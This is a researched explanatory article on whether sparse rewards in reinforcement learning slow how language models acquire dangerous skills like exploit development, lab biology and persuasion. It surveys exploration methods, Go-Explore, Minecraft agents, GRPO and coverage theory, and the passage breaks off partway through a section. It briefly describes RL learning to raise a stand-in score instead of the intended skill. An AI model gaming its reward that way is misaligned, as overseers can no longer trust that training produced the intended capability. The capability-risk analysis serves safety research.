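# Reward sparsity as a natural brake on learning dangerous capabilities

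## What is a sparse reward, and why might it slow the learning of dangerous skills?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task and making whatever scored well more likely. The score is called the reward. A reward is sparse when it is zero for nearly all attempts, usually because only complete success is rewarded. Sparse rewards are an old problem in RL because a learner that never succeeds gets no information about how to do better. They now matter for AI safety too, because developers use RL to improve large language models, and several skills that worry governments seem to have sparse rewards. The usual examples are exploit development (turning a flaw in a program into a working attack on it), laboratory biology and persuasion. Some people expect reward sparsity to be a natural brake, meaning that models will learn such skills late even if nobody acts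 to prevent it.

### A maze that pays only at the exit

In a grid maze, for example, a learner might move one square at a time, with a fixed number of moves, and earn 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for anything else. At first it explores, which means trying varied actions to find the ones that earn a reward. Here it does this by moving at random. If the maze is small, some walk will eventually reach the exit. Training then makes the moves in that walk a little more likely, so the next success comes sooner and progress speeds up. If no walk reaches the exit, every walk scores 0, and training has no basis for making some moves more likely than others. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, call this the zero-reward barrier.

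With a language model, the "walk" is a written answer or a series of computer commands. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL on language models, describes a run in which a model with 14 billion parameters practised repairing bugs in real software. Only about 5% of its attempts passed any test. The average reward was roughly 0.20 at training step 16 and 0.18 at step 146, when the run ended. The training was stable, but it taught the model no new bug-fixing ability. Each attempt contained about ten commands and earned a single score at the end, so even a success gave little indication of which commands had mattered.

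The share of whole attempts that succeed is a more useful measure of a task's difficulty than the share of steps that earn a reward. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) shows why the second measure fails. In its grid maze, three of the 101 possible moves led to the exit, so about 3% of moves were rewarded. Molinghen and Lenaerts then closed off up to four of the unrewarded moves. This raised the share of rewarded moves, yet a random walker reached the exit less often.

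That share depends heavily on what the learner knows when it enters the maze. A language model's training starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text or other data, so it does not begin RL by acting at random. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and gives the model a broad base of information. The base model is the model before the RL in question begins. It is like a learner that has read thousands of accounts of routes through other mazes but has not yet taken a step in this one. A developer can also supply a curriculum, which is a set or sequence of practice tasks that includes easier ones. In the maze, the learner might start two squares from the exit, then five, then twenty.

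### Rare, slow or ill-defined

People use the word "sparse" for several difficulties that have different causes and different remedies.

In a vast maze with one exit, success is rare. Each attempt is quick and it's clear whether it reached the exit, but a million attempts may all fail. More computing power helps because it allows more attempts. Starting with an easier maze also helps.

Training can be slow even when success is common. If the maze were small enough that half of all walks succeeded, but each result arrived a month later or each walk cost a thousand dollars, only a few scores would come in. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a new diet: anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is good for people. Dwarkesh Patel, in *RLVR might be disproportionately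 bad at science*, makes the same point about scientific theories, some of which took decades or centuries to check. In Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, the researcher Nathan Lambert describes "sparser domains" as those where feedback takes hours or days, but a task can have slow feedback without having rare success.

Delay matters within a single attempt too. In another of Molinghen and Lenaerts' grid worlds, agents had to get past lasers to reach the exit. The researchers added a reward for each crossing and varied its delay from zero to four moves. The number of rewards stayed the same, and the agents learned better the shorter the delay was.

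Finally, without the exit sign, two judges could watch the same walk and disagree about whether it succeeded. The reward is then ill-defined, meaning that the score stands in for a success nobody can measure directly or agree on. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats the problem formally. When people disagree about the right answer, a reward drawn from their preferences varies from judge to judge for the same output, and the noise grows with the disagreement. No fixed yes-or-no checker can then be right across the whole task.

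Rare success stalls RL and slow feedback makes it take longer, but with an ill-defined reward, RL may learn at full speed to do whatever raises the score, even if that isn't the intended skill. Anyone who expects a vague reward to slow the learning of a dangerous skill has to explain why training on the stand-in score would not also teach that skill.

### The argument for a brake

Put as premises, the argument runs as follows.

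1. RL reinforces only successes that occur and that a person or a program scores.
2. In dangerous domains success is rare, slow or costly to observe, or hard to define.
3. A model cannot get the skill by another route.
4. Therefore models acquire the skill late, well after skills such as mathematics and coding, where scoring is quick and clear.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition, and there is direct evidence for it. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models only for producing one exact film quotation. A model with 8 billion parameters that never produced it in 10,000 samples before RL still never produced it in 10,000 samples afterwards. The same researchers also trained a model on a single competition mathematics problem. An all-or-nothing reward raised its success rate from about 4% to 10%, while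 a reward that also gave credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92%. So premise 1 holds only if "success" covers anything that a score can rank above other attempts. However, the graded reward relied on a list of five valid parts of the solution, which somebody had to know beforehand.

Pretraining can weaken premise 2 by making success less rare, because a base model that already gives some probability to good answers will find one sooner. It may also teach the skill from text without any RL, which would contradict premise 3. Clay and colleagues point out that RL on a language model does not have to explore from scratch, which is one of the main ways it differs from classical RL.

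A curriculum affects only premise 2, because it makes some successes occur without changing how RL works. Prakash and Buvanesh tested this on a graph-search task that their base model never solved. Methods with graded rewards, incentives for variety and finer credit assignment all failed, but adding easier examples to the training set worked, with no change to the RL algorithm. When feedback is slow, a quick approximation can replace the slow test. *rbio1*, a project on training models to reason about biology, uses models of biological systems in place of new experiments because experiments are slow and costly and do not scale with computation.

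Premise 3 faces an objection from transfer, in which skill gained on one kind of task shows up on another. A model might learn to find flaws in software by learning to write and repair it, or learn to persuade by learning to explain. Lambert's Interconnects essay gives a version of this in discussing how OpenAI built Deep Research, a product that carries out long web investigations. On his reading, RL made the model more reliable at the individual tasks in an investigation, and the long behaviour came from prompting and from letting the model run. If that is right, a skill whose own reward is too sparse to learn from could still be put together from parts whose rewards are less sparse. Lambert was still mildly pessimistic about training directly on tasks with such slow feedback, since RL seems to need many tries at a problem and hard real-world tasks allow few.

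The argument probably depends most on how far skills learned in one domain transfer to others. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the policy researcher Helen Toner asks where besides mathematics and coding a computer can grade answers to hard problems, and how much gains in those areas will spill over into others. The first question is about whether success in a domain can be scored quickly and clearly, and the second is about whether that matters if a model can acquire the skill another way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* called it unclear how far improvements would extend to domains with little training data and performance that is hard to assess.

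### Verifier's law and Karpathy's test

The best-known statement of the idea behind premise 2 is the "verifier's law" that Wei proposed in 2025. It holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei breaks verifiability into five properties:

- objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is
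- fast: checking a solution takes seconds
- scalable: many solutions can go through the check at once
- low noise: the result of the check follows the quality of the solution closely
- continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are

The reasoning is that when all five properties hold, a model can learn more per unit of time, because training can take many steps and each step provides a lot of information. Wei thinks this is also why progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

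The evidence for Wei's law is weaker than the word "law" suggests. Wei points out that AI has solved most of the popular benchmarks, and that nearly all of them have the first four properties. But Wei also remarks that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular, so the record contains few hard-to-verify tasks on which AI could have succeeded or failed. The brake argument depends on the less tested half of the law, the claim that hard-to-verify tasks stay unsolved. Success on easily verified tasks does not show this, particularly if skill transfers from one kind of task to the other.

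The law also has little to do with how rarely attempts succeed. Anyone can quickly check whether a combination lock has opened, and nobody would dispute the result, but random guessing almost never opens it. Of the five properties, only continuous reward bears on this rarity, because a lock that clicked at each correct digit would be easy to open. People can also make a task more verifiable. Wei observes that preparatory work can make a tedious check trivial, as an answer key does for a mathematics contest and a good set of tests does for a programming exercise. A domain that scores badly today may therefore score well after someone builds the tests.

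Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, offers a shorter test, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), based on how far an AI can "practice" a task. The environment must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. Wei's list covers most of this, but not resetting. A learner in a maze can return to the entrance after every attempt, but a person cannot unhear an argument, and a used tissue sample cannot be restored.

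In a later comment that Willison (2026) also quotes, Karpathy applied the idea to a dangerous skill. Karpathy attributed AI's "dramatic strides" in restructuring code and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities partly to explicit, verifiable rewards, and contrasted these skills with writing, which is much harder to judge. Karpathy also said that the coding and security skills are worth more to business customers, so developers put most of their effort into them. This makes it harder to test whether sparse rewards slow learning, because a skill may lag either because its reward is sparse or because no company has tried very hard to train it. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* cautions that verification might turn out to be more difficult than training the models.

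The table applies Wei's five properties to the three domains. The entries are predictions to be tested. They describe each skill as practised in the world, because a written exam on any of them would be easy to mark.

| Domain | Objective truth | Fast | Scalable | Low noise | Continuous reward | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit development | Yes: the attack works or it does not | Mostly: seconds to minutes | Yes: software copies cheaply | Mostly, if the check is sound | Weak: often all or nothing | Little brake once first successes occur |
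| Laboratory biology | Mostly: the experiment works or it does not | No: often days or weeks | No: needs benches, materials and staff | Mixed: a good plan can fail in clumsy hands | Partly: some results are measured quantities | Strong brake, unless a substitute for the experiment is good enough |
| Persuasion | Disputed: stated opinion, lasting belief or action? | Minutes for a survey answer, months for a lasting change | Limited: needs many people or simulated ones | No: people and topics differ widely | Yes: opinion scales have many points | Brake on lasting influence, weaker on survey answers |

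The persuasion row needs the most defence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most experiments measure how far people say they agree with a statement before and after they read text from an AI system or talk to it. This gives a quick, finely graded score, but it may not be the right one. In one experiment in the report, researchers went back to participants after two months to see whether the change had lasted, and researchers disagree about where legitimate persuasion ends and manipulation begins. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) says that measuring models' persuasive ability is inherently challenging because what persuades people varies so much between domains.

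If the entries are roughly right, the main obstacle to learning differs by skill. In exploit development, it is the rarity of success. Verifier's law mostly leaves out this obstacle, which is also the one that pretraining and curricula address most directly. In biology, the main obstacle is the time and money each result takes, and in persuasion it is uncertainty about what to score.

### What a model can do, and what a person can do with it

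The argument that sparse rewards slow the learning of dangerous skills is about what a model can do itself. Much of the evidence about danger instead concerns uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources such as internet search. Uplift can be larger or smaller than the model's own skill would suggest.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave computer-based biology problems to two groups of novices, one with access to language models and one with only the internet. The group with models was 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Yet the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting as much out of the models as they could have.

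The gap looks wider in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which access to models did not improve novices' completion of the main sequence of tasks. Few people in either group completed it, which limits what the result can show. Models from the same period had scored very well on written tests. OpenAI's o3, for example, beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report also cites research outside biology in which a model's accuracy on its own did not reliably predict how well people performed with it.

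A trial in which novices gain nothing is therefore weak evidence for the brake, because the model may have the relevant knowledge while the novices lack the manual skill or don't know what to ask. Large uplift does not refute premise 1, since the help may come from text the model read in pretraining rather than from RL. The difference between a model's skill and the uplift it gives novices matters more in some domains than in others. A model with access to a computer can attempt an exploit without a human assistant, and a chatbot can try to persuade the person it is talking to, but laboratory work in biology mostly still needs a person to carry it out.

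## Why is it so hard to learn from rare success without prior knowledge?

A learner that knows nothing about a task has to find its first success by luck, and the odds get exponentially worse as the number of steps that must all go right increases. This is the mathematical core of the case for a natural brake. All the ways around this problem, some of which work extremely well, depend on either the task showing signs of progress before the final success or someone supplying knowledge in advance.

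### The arithmetic of a combination lock

Suppose a lock opens only after one correct sequence of H steps, with A choices at each step. A random attempt gets each step right with probability 1/A and the whole sequence right with probability 1/Aᴴ. With four choices and ten steps, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences, so about one attempt in a million succeeds. With twenty steps, it is about one in a trillion. At a thousand attempts per second, the ten-step lock would take about 17 minutes to open on average, and the twenty-step lock about 35 years. A computer a thousand times faster would open the twenty-step lock in under two weeks, but adding five steps would bring the wait back to about 35 years.

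Now suppose the lock clicks after every correct step. The learner can try the choices for the first step until it gets a click, keep the one that worked and go on to the next step. This takes at most four guesses per step, so at most 40 for the ten-step lock and 80 for the twenty-step lock. There are as many possible sequences as before, but each extra step now adds at most four guesses instead of multiplying the total by four.

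Learning remains hard after the first success. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) analyses a learner that moves left or right along a line of positions, with a reward at the right-hand end. The first success teaches this learner only the last move. It must then reach the position one step earlier by luck to learn the second-to-last move, and so on back to the start. If the reward is 20 moves away, this takes at least 2¹⁹ + 2¹⁸ + … + 1 samples in expectation, or about a million, and the first success accounts for half of them. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar positions reduces the number to 20 × (20 + 20 + 2) = 840 if there are also 20 positions to the left of the start. Adding a learned reward for intermediate positions reduces it to at most 42.

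Intermediate rewards can mislead, though. *PC-PG* (2020) describes a deliberately difficult pair of locks in which a random action has a one-in-ten chance of being correct at each step. The learner loses 1/H of a point for every correct step, while a wrong step leads to a dead end with no penalty. A learner that follows these small rewards learns to fail as early as possible. One lock has 5 points at the end and the other has 2, but the learner isn't told which is which, so after opening one it still has to go back and try the other.

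### How much a pass or a fail can teach

In information theory, a pass/fail reward for an attempt that succeeds with probability p carries an average of −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. This average peaks at 1 bit when the success rate is 50% and falls to about 0.08 bits when it is 1%. Most of that information comes from the rare successes. Each success carries about 6.6 bits, while each failure carries less than 0.02 because failure was already likely.

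The ten-step lock has 2²⁰ sequences, so identifying the right one takes 20 bits of information. A blind attempt supplies about 0.00002 bits. At that rate, it takes roughly a million attempts, which agrees with the earlier calculation. A click that comes on one guess in four supplies about 0.8 bits, about 40,000 times as much.

A learner can also get information without succeeding. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) includes a problem called the cheating code, in which a few special actions each reveal one binary digit of the best action's number. Twenty digits are enough to identify the best of a million actions. Two standard exploration strategies still lose an amount of reward that grows with the square root of the number of actions (1,000 here), while a strategy that deliberately spends some tries on the revealing actions can reduce this to the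 logarithm (about 20). A learner therefore does much better when it has another source of information and a reason to use it than when it can only guess.

Toby Ord applied the information argument to language models in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, a model sees the right answer after every token (a word or piece of a word) that it predicts. Ord estimates that each token provides up to 16 bits of information early in training and about 3 bits for most of it. In RL with a pass/fail reward, the model gets at most 1 bit, and only after writing out a whole attempt. Attempts by the reasoning models of 2025 ran to more than 10,000 tokens, so the models got less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that an attempt takes a million tokens. Overall, he estimates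 that RL on long tasks provides between a thousandth and a millionth of the information that pretraining provides for the same amount of computation.

Ord cautions that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that neither kind of training necessarily reaches its limit. A reward that gives partial scores can carry more than 1 bit, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Some bits are also more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, whereas much of pretraining goes toward details like the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Ord concedes that the argument may therefore be much weaker than it first seems.

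The estimate also mostly reflects the length of attempts rather than the rarity of success, because it assumes the ideal success rate of 50%. At a success rate of 1%, it would be about 12 times worse. For the brake argument, this means that learning long tasks by RL takes a lot of computing power even when the model is fairly good at them. A developer with enough computing power can still train a model on such tasks, unless no attempt ever succeeds.

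Ord guesses that RL has worked so well anyway because it teaches narrow skills in great depth. For example, a program that beat every human at Go could not play noughts and crosses. Pretraining, in contrast, gives breadth. If he is right, RL on mathematics would do little for an unrelated dangerous skill, which would support the premise that a model cannot easily get such a skill by another route. But Ord does not test this hypothesis.

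Ord's follow-up paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, uses OpenAI's published charts to estimate how performance responds to more RL. Raising a score on a mathematics contest from 20% to 80% took about 10,000 times as much RL computation, whereas letting the model write longer answers achieved the same gain with 100 times as much computation per answer. Ord considers this consistent with RL's low information efficiency, but the link is weaker than it looks. A constant inefficiency would multiply the computation needed for every score by the same factor, so the ratio between the amounts needed for 80% and 20% would not change. That ratio would grow if efficiency got worse as training went on, which might happen if the attempts keep getting longer. Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), calls the data on RL scaling thin and points out that the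 cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast.

### Montezuma's Revenge

For years, researchers used an Atari game called Montezuma's Revenge as the standard test of learning from rare rewards. The player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys to open doors, and even with perfect play the rewards are hundreds of steps apart. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) reported that most published agents scored close to zero on average and never reached most of the 24 rooms on the first level. The average human score is 4,753.

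Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) noted in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that an agent pressing buttons at random in this game picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. Later algorithms with no special method of exploration reached about 2,500 points. Early algorithms therefore scored near zero partly because they failed to learn from rare successes.

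The first large improvement came from novelty bonuses, which are extra rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations. The simplest kind counts the number of times N that the agent has been in a situation and gives a bonus proportional to 1/√N. This doesn't work directly on a video game, because almost every screen differs from all earlier ones by a few pixels and nearly every count would be zero. Bellemare and colleagues estimated the count instead. They trained a model of how probable each screen was, given the screens so far, and measured how much that probability rose after training the model on that screen once more. If it rises from ρ to ρ′, the "pseudo-count" is ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ). For a screen that made up 10 of the 100 screens so far, an exact model would go from 10/100 to 11/101, and the formula gives 10. A less exact model generalizes across similar screens, so a new image of a familiar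 room can still get a high pseudo-count.

In the experiments, a completely new screen earned a bonus of 0.5, and one with a pseudo-count of 100 earned 0.005. The agent could find its way through 15 rooms within 50 million frames of play, and in one run it consistently scored 6,600.

Burda and colleagues found a simpler way to detect novelty, which they called random network distillation. They used a neural network with fixed random weights to turn each screen into a list of numbers. They then trained a second network to predict those numbers on the screens the agent had visited. The bonus is the second network's prediction error, which is small on familiar screens and large on new ones.

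Predicting the random network's output avoids a problem with earlier bonuses, many of which rewarded the agent for failing to predict what would happen next. An agent with that kind of bonus can get stuck in front of anything random, such as a television showing static. Burda and colleagues saw this happen in their version of the game, which sometimes repeated the agent's last move at random. An agent rewarded for wrong predictions went back and forth between two rooms, because it could never tell whether one more step would take it across the boundary, and it scored 400 points. The random network always gives the same output for the same screen, so the predictor can eventually learn it and the bonus fades. With this bonus the agent averaged 8,152 points, against 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without it, and often found 22 of the 24 rooms. Even when the researchers removed the game's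 own score from training, the agent found more than half the rooms.

Random network distillation found no positive reward on Pitfall!, another Atari game with very sparse rewards. It rarely finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, which has six doors and only four single-use keys. The last two doors need a key each, so the player has to leave two easier doors shut and forgo the immediate reward for opening them. Burda and colleagues concluded that the bonus handles short-term choices well but not plans this long. On the pair of locks in *PC-PG*, the method found the larger prize in only about half of the runs.

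*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) traces such failures to two causes. An agent can lose track of a promising place once the bonus there has faded. It may also be unable to get back, because its random exploratory moves throw it off course. The paper's method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the situations the agent has reached and the best known route to each. Similar screens are grouped together as one situation. The method repeatedly picks a situation from the archive, returns to it without exploring on the way, explores from there with random moves, and adds anything new to the archive. A later stage uses the best routes to train an agent that can cope with random disturbances.

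In the lock example, Go-Explore returns to the fourth correct step and tries choices for the fifth, so it does not have to guess the first four again. The main version returns by reloading a saved copy of the exact game state. This is easy with a simulator, but it is a stronger requirement than Karpathy's resettable environment, because the agent has to restart from the middle of an attempt. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that returns by playing the game instead of loading saved states, and its scores were still far above the human average.

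| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RL, no bonus (Burda and colleagues) | 2,497 | 0 | Finding rewards by luck |
| Random network distillation (Burda and colleagues) | 8,152 | −3 | New situations look new |
| Go-Explore (Ecoffet and colleagues) | 43,791 | 6,954 | Saved states; similar screens grouped together |
| Go-Explore with game knowledge | 1,731,645 | 102,571 | Saved states; a person chooses what to track, such as room and keys |
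| Go-Explore with game knowledge, no saved states | 97,728 | 20,093 | A person chooses what to track; many restarts |
| Average human | 4,753 | about 6,460 | |

Training budgets differ between the rows, so only large gaps in score mean much. The largest gap comes from adding a small amount of human knowledge. When Ecoffet and colleagues programmed Go-Explore to track the room, position, level and keys, its score rose about fortyfold and passed the human world record of 1.2 million.

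Go-Explore had a similar result outside games, with a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for putting an object on a particular shelf. PPO, a standard RL algorithm, found no reward in a billion frames, and neither did a method with a count-based bonus that used the same knowledge of the task as Go-Explore. Simulated robots trained from routes Go-Explore had found succeeded in 99% of trials.

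All of these methods need visible progress before the reward arrives. They do well when there are far fewer distinguishable situations than possible sequences of actions, as in a game with 24 rooms. With a lock that shows no change until it opens, a novelty bonus has nothing to reward and Go-Explore has no partial success to store. Whether a dangerous skill is more like the game or the lock depends on what the learner can observe along the way, which can't be inferred from the sparsity of the final reward.

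### Two routes to a diamond

Researchers can compare learning with and without human data in Minecraft, a game in which players dig and build in a randomly generated world. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, smelt the iron and then dig deep underground. This takes an experienced person about 20 minutes.

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used human data to train a Minecraft agent in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*. The agent used the same mouse and keyboard controls as people, at 20 actions per second. Cutting one log from a tree therefore took 60 attack actions in a row, even if the agent was already facing the tree. The researchers put the chance that a random agent does this at (1/2)⁶⁰, which is less than one in a quintillion. An agent trained by RL from scratch earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably.

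The internet has plenty of videos of people playing Minecraft, but they don't show which keys the player pressed. Baker and colleagues therefore paid contractors to play while software recorded their keys and mouse movements. They trained a model on about 2,000 hours of these recordings to work out each action from the frames before and after it. They then used that model to label about 70,000 hours of online video, and trained the agent to imitate the players. Finally, they trained the agent with RL, rewarding it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

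Imitation helped RL only where it made the needed actions likely enough to be tried. Starting from the general video model, RL taught the agent everything up to mining iron ore and building a furnace, but got stuck on smelting the iron. The researchers think the video model was too unlikely to smelt iron, even with all the materials in hand, so RL had almost nothing to reinforce. This is the zero-reward barrier again, partway through a task. When they first trained the agent further to imitate videos of the early game, RL got past this point. The agent then found diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute games and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players found diamonds in 15% of games and made the pickaxe in 12%.

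RL could also destroy the knowledge it depended on. Without a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, the agent never got past the first few items, probably because it forgot the later skills before it got far enough to be rewarded for them.

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a curriculum. DreamerV3 trains a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will get after each action. A second network chooses actions and a third estimates future rewards, and both learn from sequences that the world model generates. The agent can therefore get a lot of practice from each real step in the game.

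*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, gives the success rates. All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, and none of the agents trained with the three comparison algorithms did. Even at the end of training, though, DreamerV3 got a diamond in only 0.4% of games. Each agent trained on only one graphics processor for nine days, whereas the largest video model of Baker and colleagues took 720 processors for about as long.

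This result refutes the claim that RL from scratch can never learn long tasks with sparse rewards. It does not contradict the arithmetic of the lock, because the agent was rewarded for partial progress. In each game, the agent earned a point the first time it obtained each of twelve items, from a log through planks, a wooden pickaxe and an iron ingot to the diamond. It could also see which of these items it had already obtained. The controls were easier too, since crafting an item took a single action and the researchers changed block breaking so that the agent did not have to hold a key down for long.

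These changes probably account for much of the difference between the two projects. In the easier environment, even PPO, with no world model and no human data, averaged 5.1, or about five of the twelve items. The agent that Baker and colleagues trained from scratch could not reliably get the first item. DreamerV3 did better than PPO, averaging 9.1, but its task was much easier than learning with a mouse, a keyboard and a reward only for the diamond.

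Hafner and colleagues also ran DreamerV3 on Montezuma's Revenge, a game with no added intermediate rewards. It scored 1,852, compared with 2,368 for their own PPO agent, and less than half the human average. A good world model evidently doesn't replace a method of exploration when rewards are that far apart.

DreamerV3 learned without human demonstrations, but people who knew the game had written the list of twelve items. The brake argument therefore depends on whether someone can write such a list for a dangerous skill and check each item automatically. If so, a learner may not need demonstrations; otherwise, it needs some other way to make the first success likely.

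The next version of Dreamer, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), went back to using human data. The agent first learns from recordings of people playing Minecraft, then practises by RL inside its world model. At test time, a series of prompts directs it through the intermediate tasks towards a diamond. Large language models are closer to this agent than to DreamerV3 because they too start RL after training on a great deal of human behaviour, mostly text.

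## How much does pretraining change the chance of a first success?

Pretraining can greatly raise the chance of a first success, because gains at each step multiply. A random attempt at the ten-step lock succeeds about once in a million tries. If pretraining raised the chance of a correct choice at each step from 1/4 to 1/2, one attempt in 1,024 would succeed, and at 9/10 about one in three would. With twenty steps, the success rates would be about one in a million at 1/2 and one in eight at 9/10. RL can therefore get started on a task the base model is bad at, as long as the training run contains some successes. A recent experiment gives a first estimate of how many are needed.

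### Learning from a group of attempts

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used RL algorithm for language models, compares several attempts at the same problem with each other.

1. The model makes several attempts at one problem, say 16.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward, here 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. The difference is the attempt's "advantage".
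4. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size.

If one of the 16 attempts succeeds, the average reward is 1/16, or 0.0625. The success then has an advantage of 0.9375 and each failure has an advantage of −0.0625. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. Some versions of GRPO also divide the advantages by the spread of rewards in the group, which gives a rare success more weight but still provides no signal when every attempt fails.

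If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of N attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For groups of 16, that probability is about 15% if one attempt in 100 succeeds and 0.16% if one in 10,000 does. In the second case, the model learns nothing from more than 99.8% of the groups, although they still use computing power.

### What coverage does and does not limit

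Coverage is how much probability the base model already gives to good answers. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with a ratio:

C = the largest value, over all problems x and answers y, of π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

Here π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the base model gives answer y to problem x, and π\*(y|x) is the probability under the best model that training could produce. If the best model would write a certain proof half the time and the base model writes it once in 2,000 attempts, the ratio π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is 1,000. C is roughly the number of answers a developer must sample from the base model to get a good one, so a large C means poor coverage.

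Foster and his co-authors proved that the number of answers an algorithm must generate is at least on the order of the smaller of C and exp(R/β), where R is the largest possible reward and β sets the penalty for moving away from the base model. A heavy penalty can lower this bound because it keeps the target close to the base model, which leaves less to find. The bound holds for any algorithm that learns by sampling answers from the model and observing their rewards, at least for the simplified class of models in the proof. It does not apply when a developer uses other information, such as worked solutions or easier practice tasks.

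The number of answers that someone has to score need not grow with C. An algorithm that only samples and waits needs about C scores, but one that deliberately picks informative answers can manage with far fewer. Foster and colleagues give such an algorithm, which uses extra sampling from the base model to narrow the search. This weakens the brake argument where scoring an answer costs much more than generating one, as in laboratory biology. Poor coverage would then require more computing but not necessarily more experiments. However, the result assumes that a known list of features describes each answer, so that the score of one answer gives information about others. A silent combination lock fits that assumption badly, because a failed combination reveals almost nothing about the rest.

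Under stronger assumptions, a learner that can return to the middle of an answer and continue from there needs good coverage only of each next token, rather than of the whole answer. Go-Explore could similarly return to intermediate points in Montezuma's Revenge and continue from them.

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how next-token prediction gives a model coverage. They define a "coverage profile" for a budget of N attempts as the probability that an answer drawn from the pretraining data is at least N times less likely under the model than in the data. For example, if an answer makes up 10% of the data for some problem and the model gives it a 1% probability, the ratio is 10, so the answer counts as missed when N is 5 but not when N is 100. They proved that a good profile is necessary and sufficient for the success of Best-of-N, which draws N answers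 and keeps the one with the highest reward. For RL methods such as GRPO, they say only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary.

One result from Chen and colleagues counts against a simple use of the lock arithmetic. A model's total prediction error generally grows with the length of the answer, and a calculation based on that error implies that the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with length. Yet when they trained models on a graph-reasoning task at three lengths, the coverage profile ended up about the same at each. They also proved that coverage can avoid this dependence on length. A long task may therefore be within reach of a pretrained model if the training data contain good answers to that kind of task.

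That condition is hard to meet for rare skills. Chen and colleagues think next-token prediction is unlikely to cover a task that the training data do not cover. In their example, an event is so rare that it never occurs in the training sample, and the fitted model gives it a probability of zero. This barely affects the coverage profile as they define it, because the profile weights the miss by how often the event occurs. A model can therefore have excellent coverage on average but no coverage of a particular rare skill. Attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from pretraining data rely on this reasoning.

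### The key and the hammer

These theorems don't specify how many successes a training run needs. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues measured this in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), using models whose chance of success they could set in advance. They generated nine million puzzle games and trained small language models on them from scratch.

In each game, one or more obstacles block the exit of a room, and two tools lie next to each obstacle. A locked chest might come with a key and a hammer. Normally the key opens the chest 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In the main rarity experiments, the lock has changed in 5% of cases, so the key never works and the hammer does. A failed key always produces the same message, "nothing", so the player can't tell bad luck from a changed lock.

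After the key has failed k times, the probability that the lock has changed is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ). This is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. If the player has only one more try, the hammer is the better choice once this probability passes about 44%. The best player therefore tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

To make this switch rarer, the researchers mixed in games by a player who kept using the key until it had failed four times, which was too late to matter. By changing the mixture, they varied how often players in the training games chose the hammer after two failures, from one decision in 23 to one in 23,000. The base models reproduced the behavior in their training games. The researchers then trained them with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for leaving the room within a step limit and 0 otherwise. A standard run contained 102,400 attempts.

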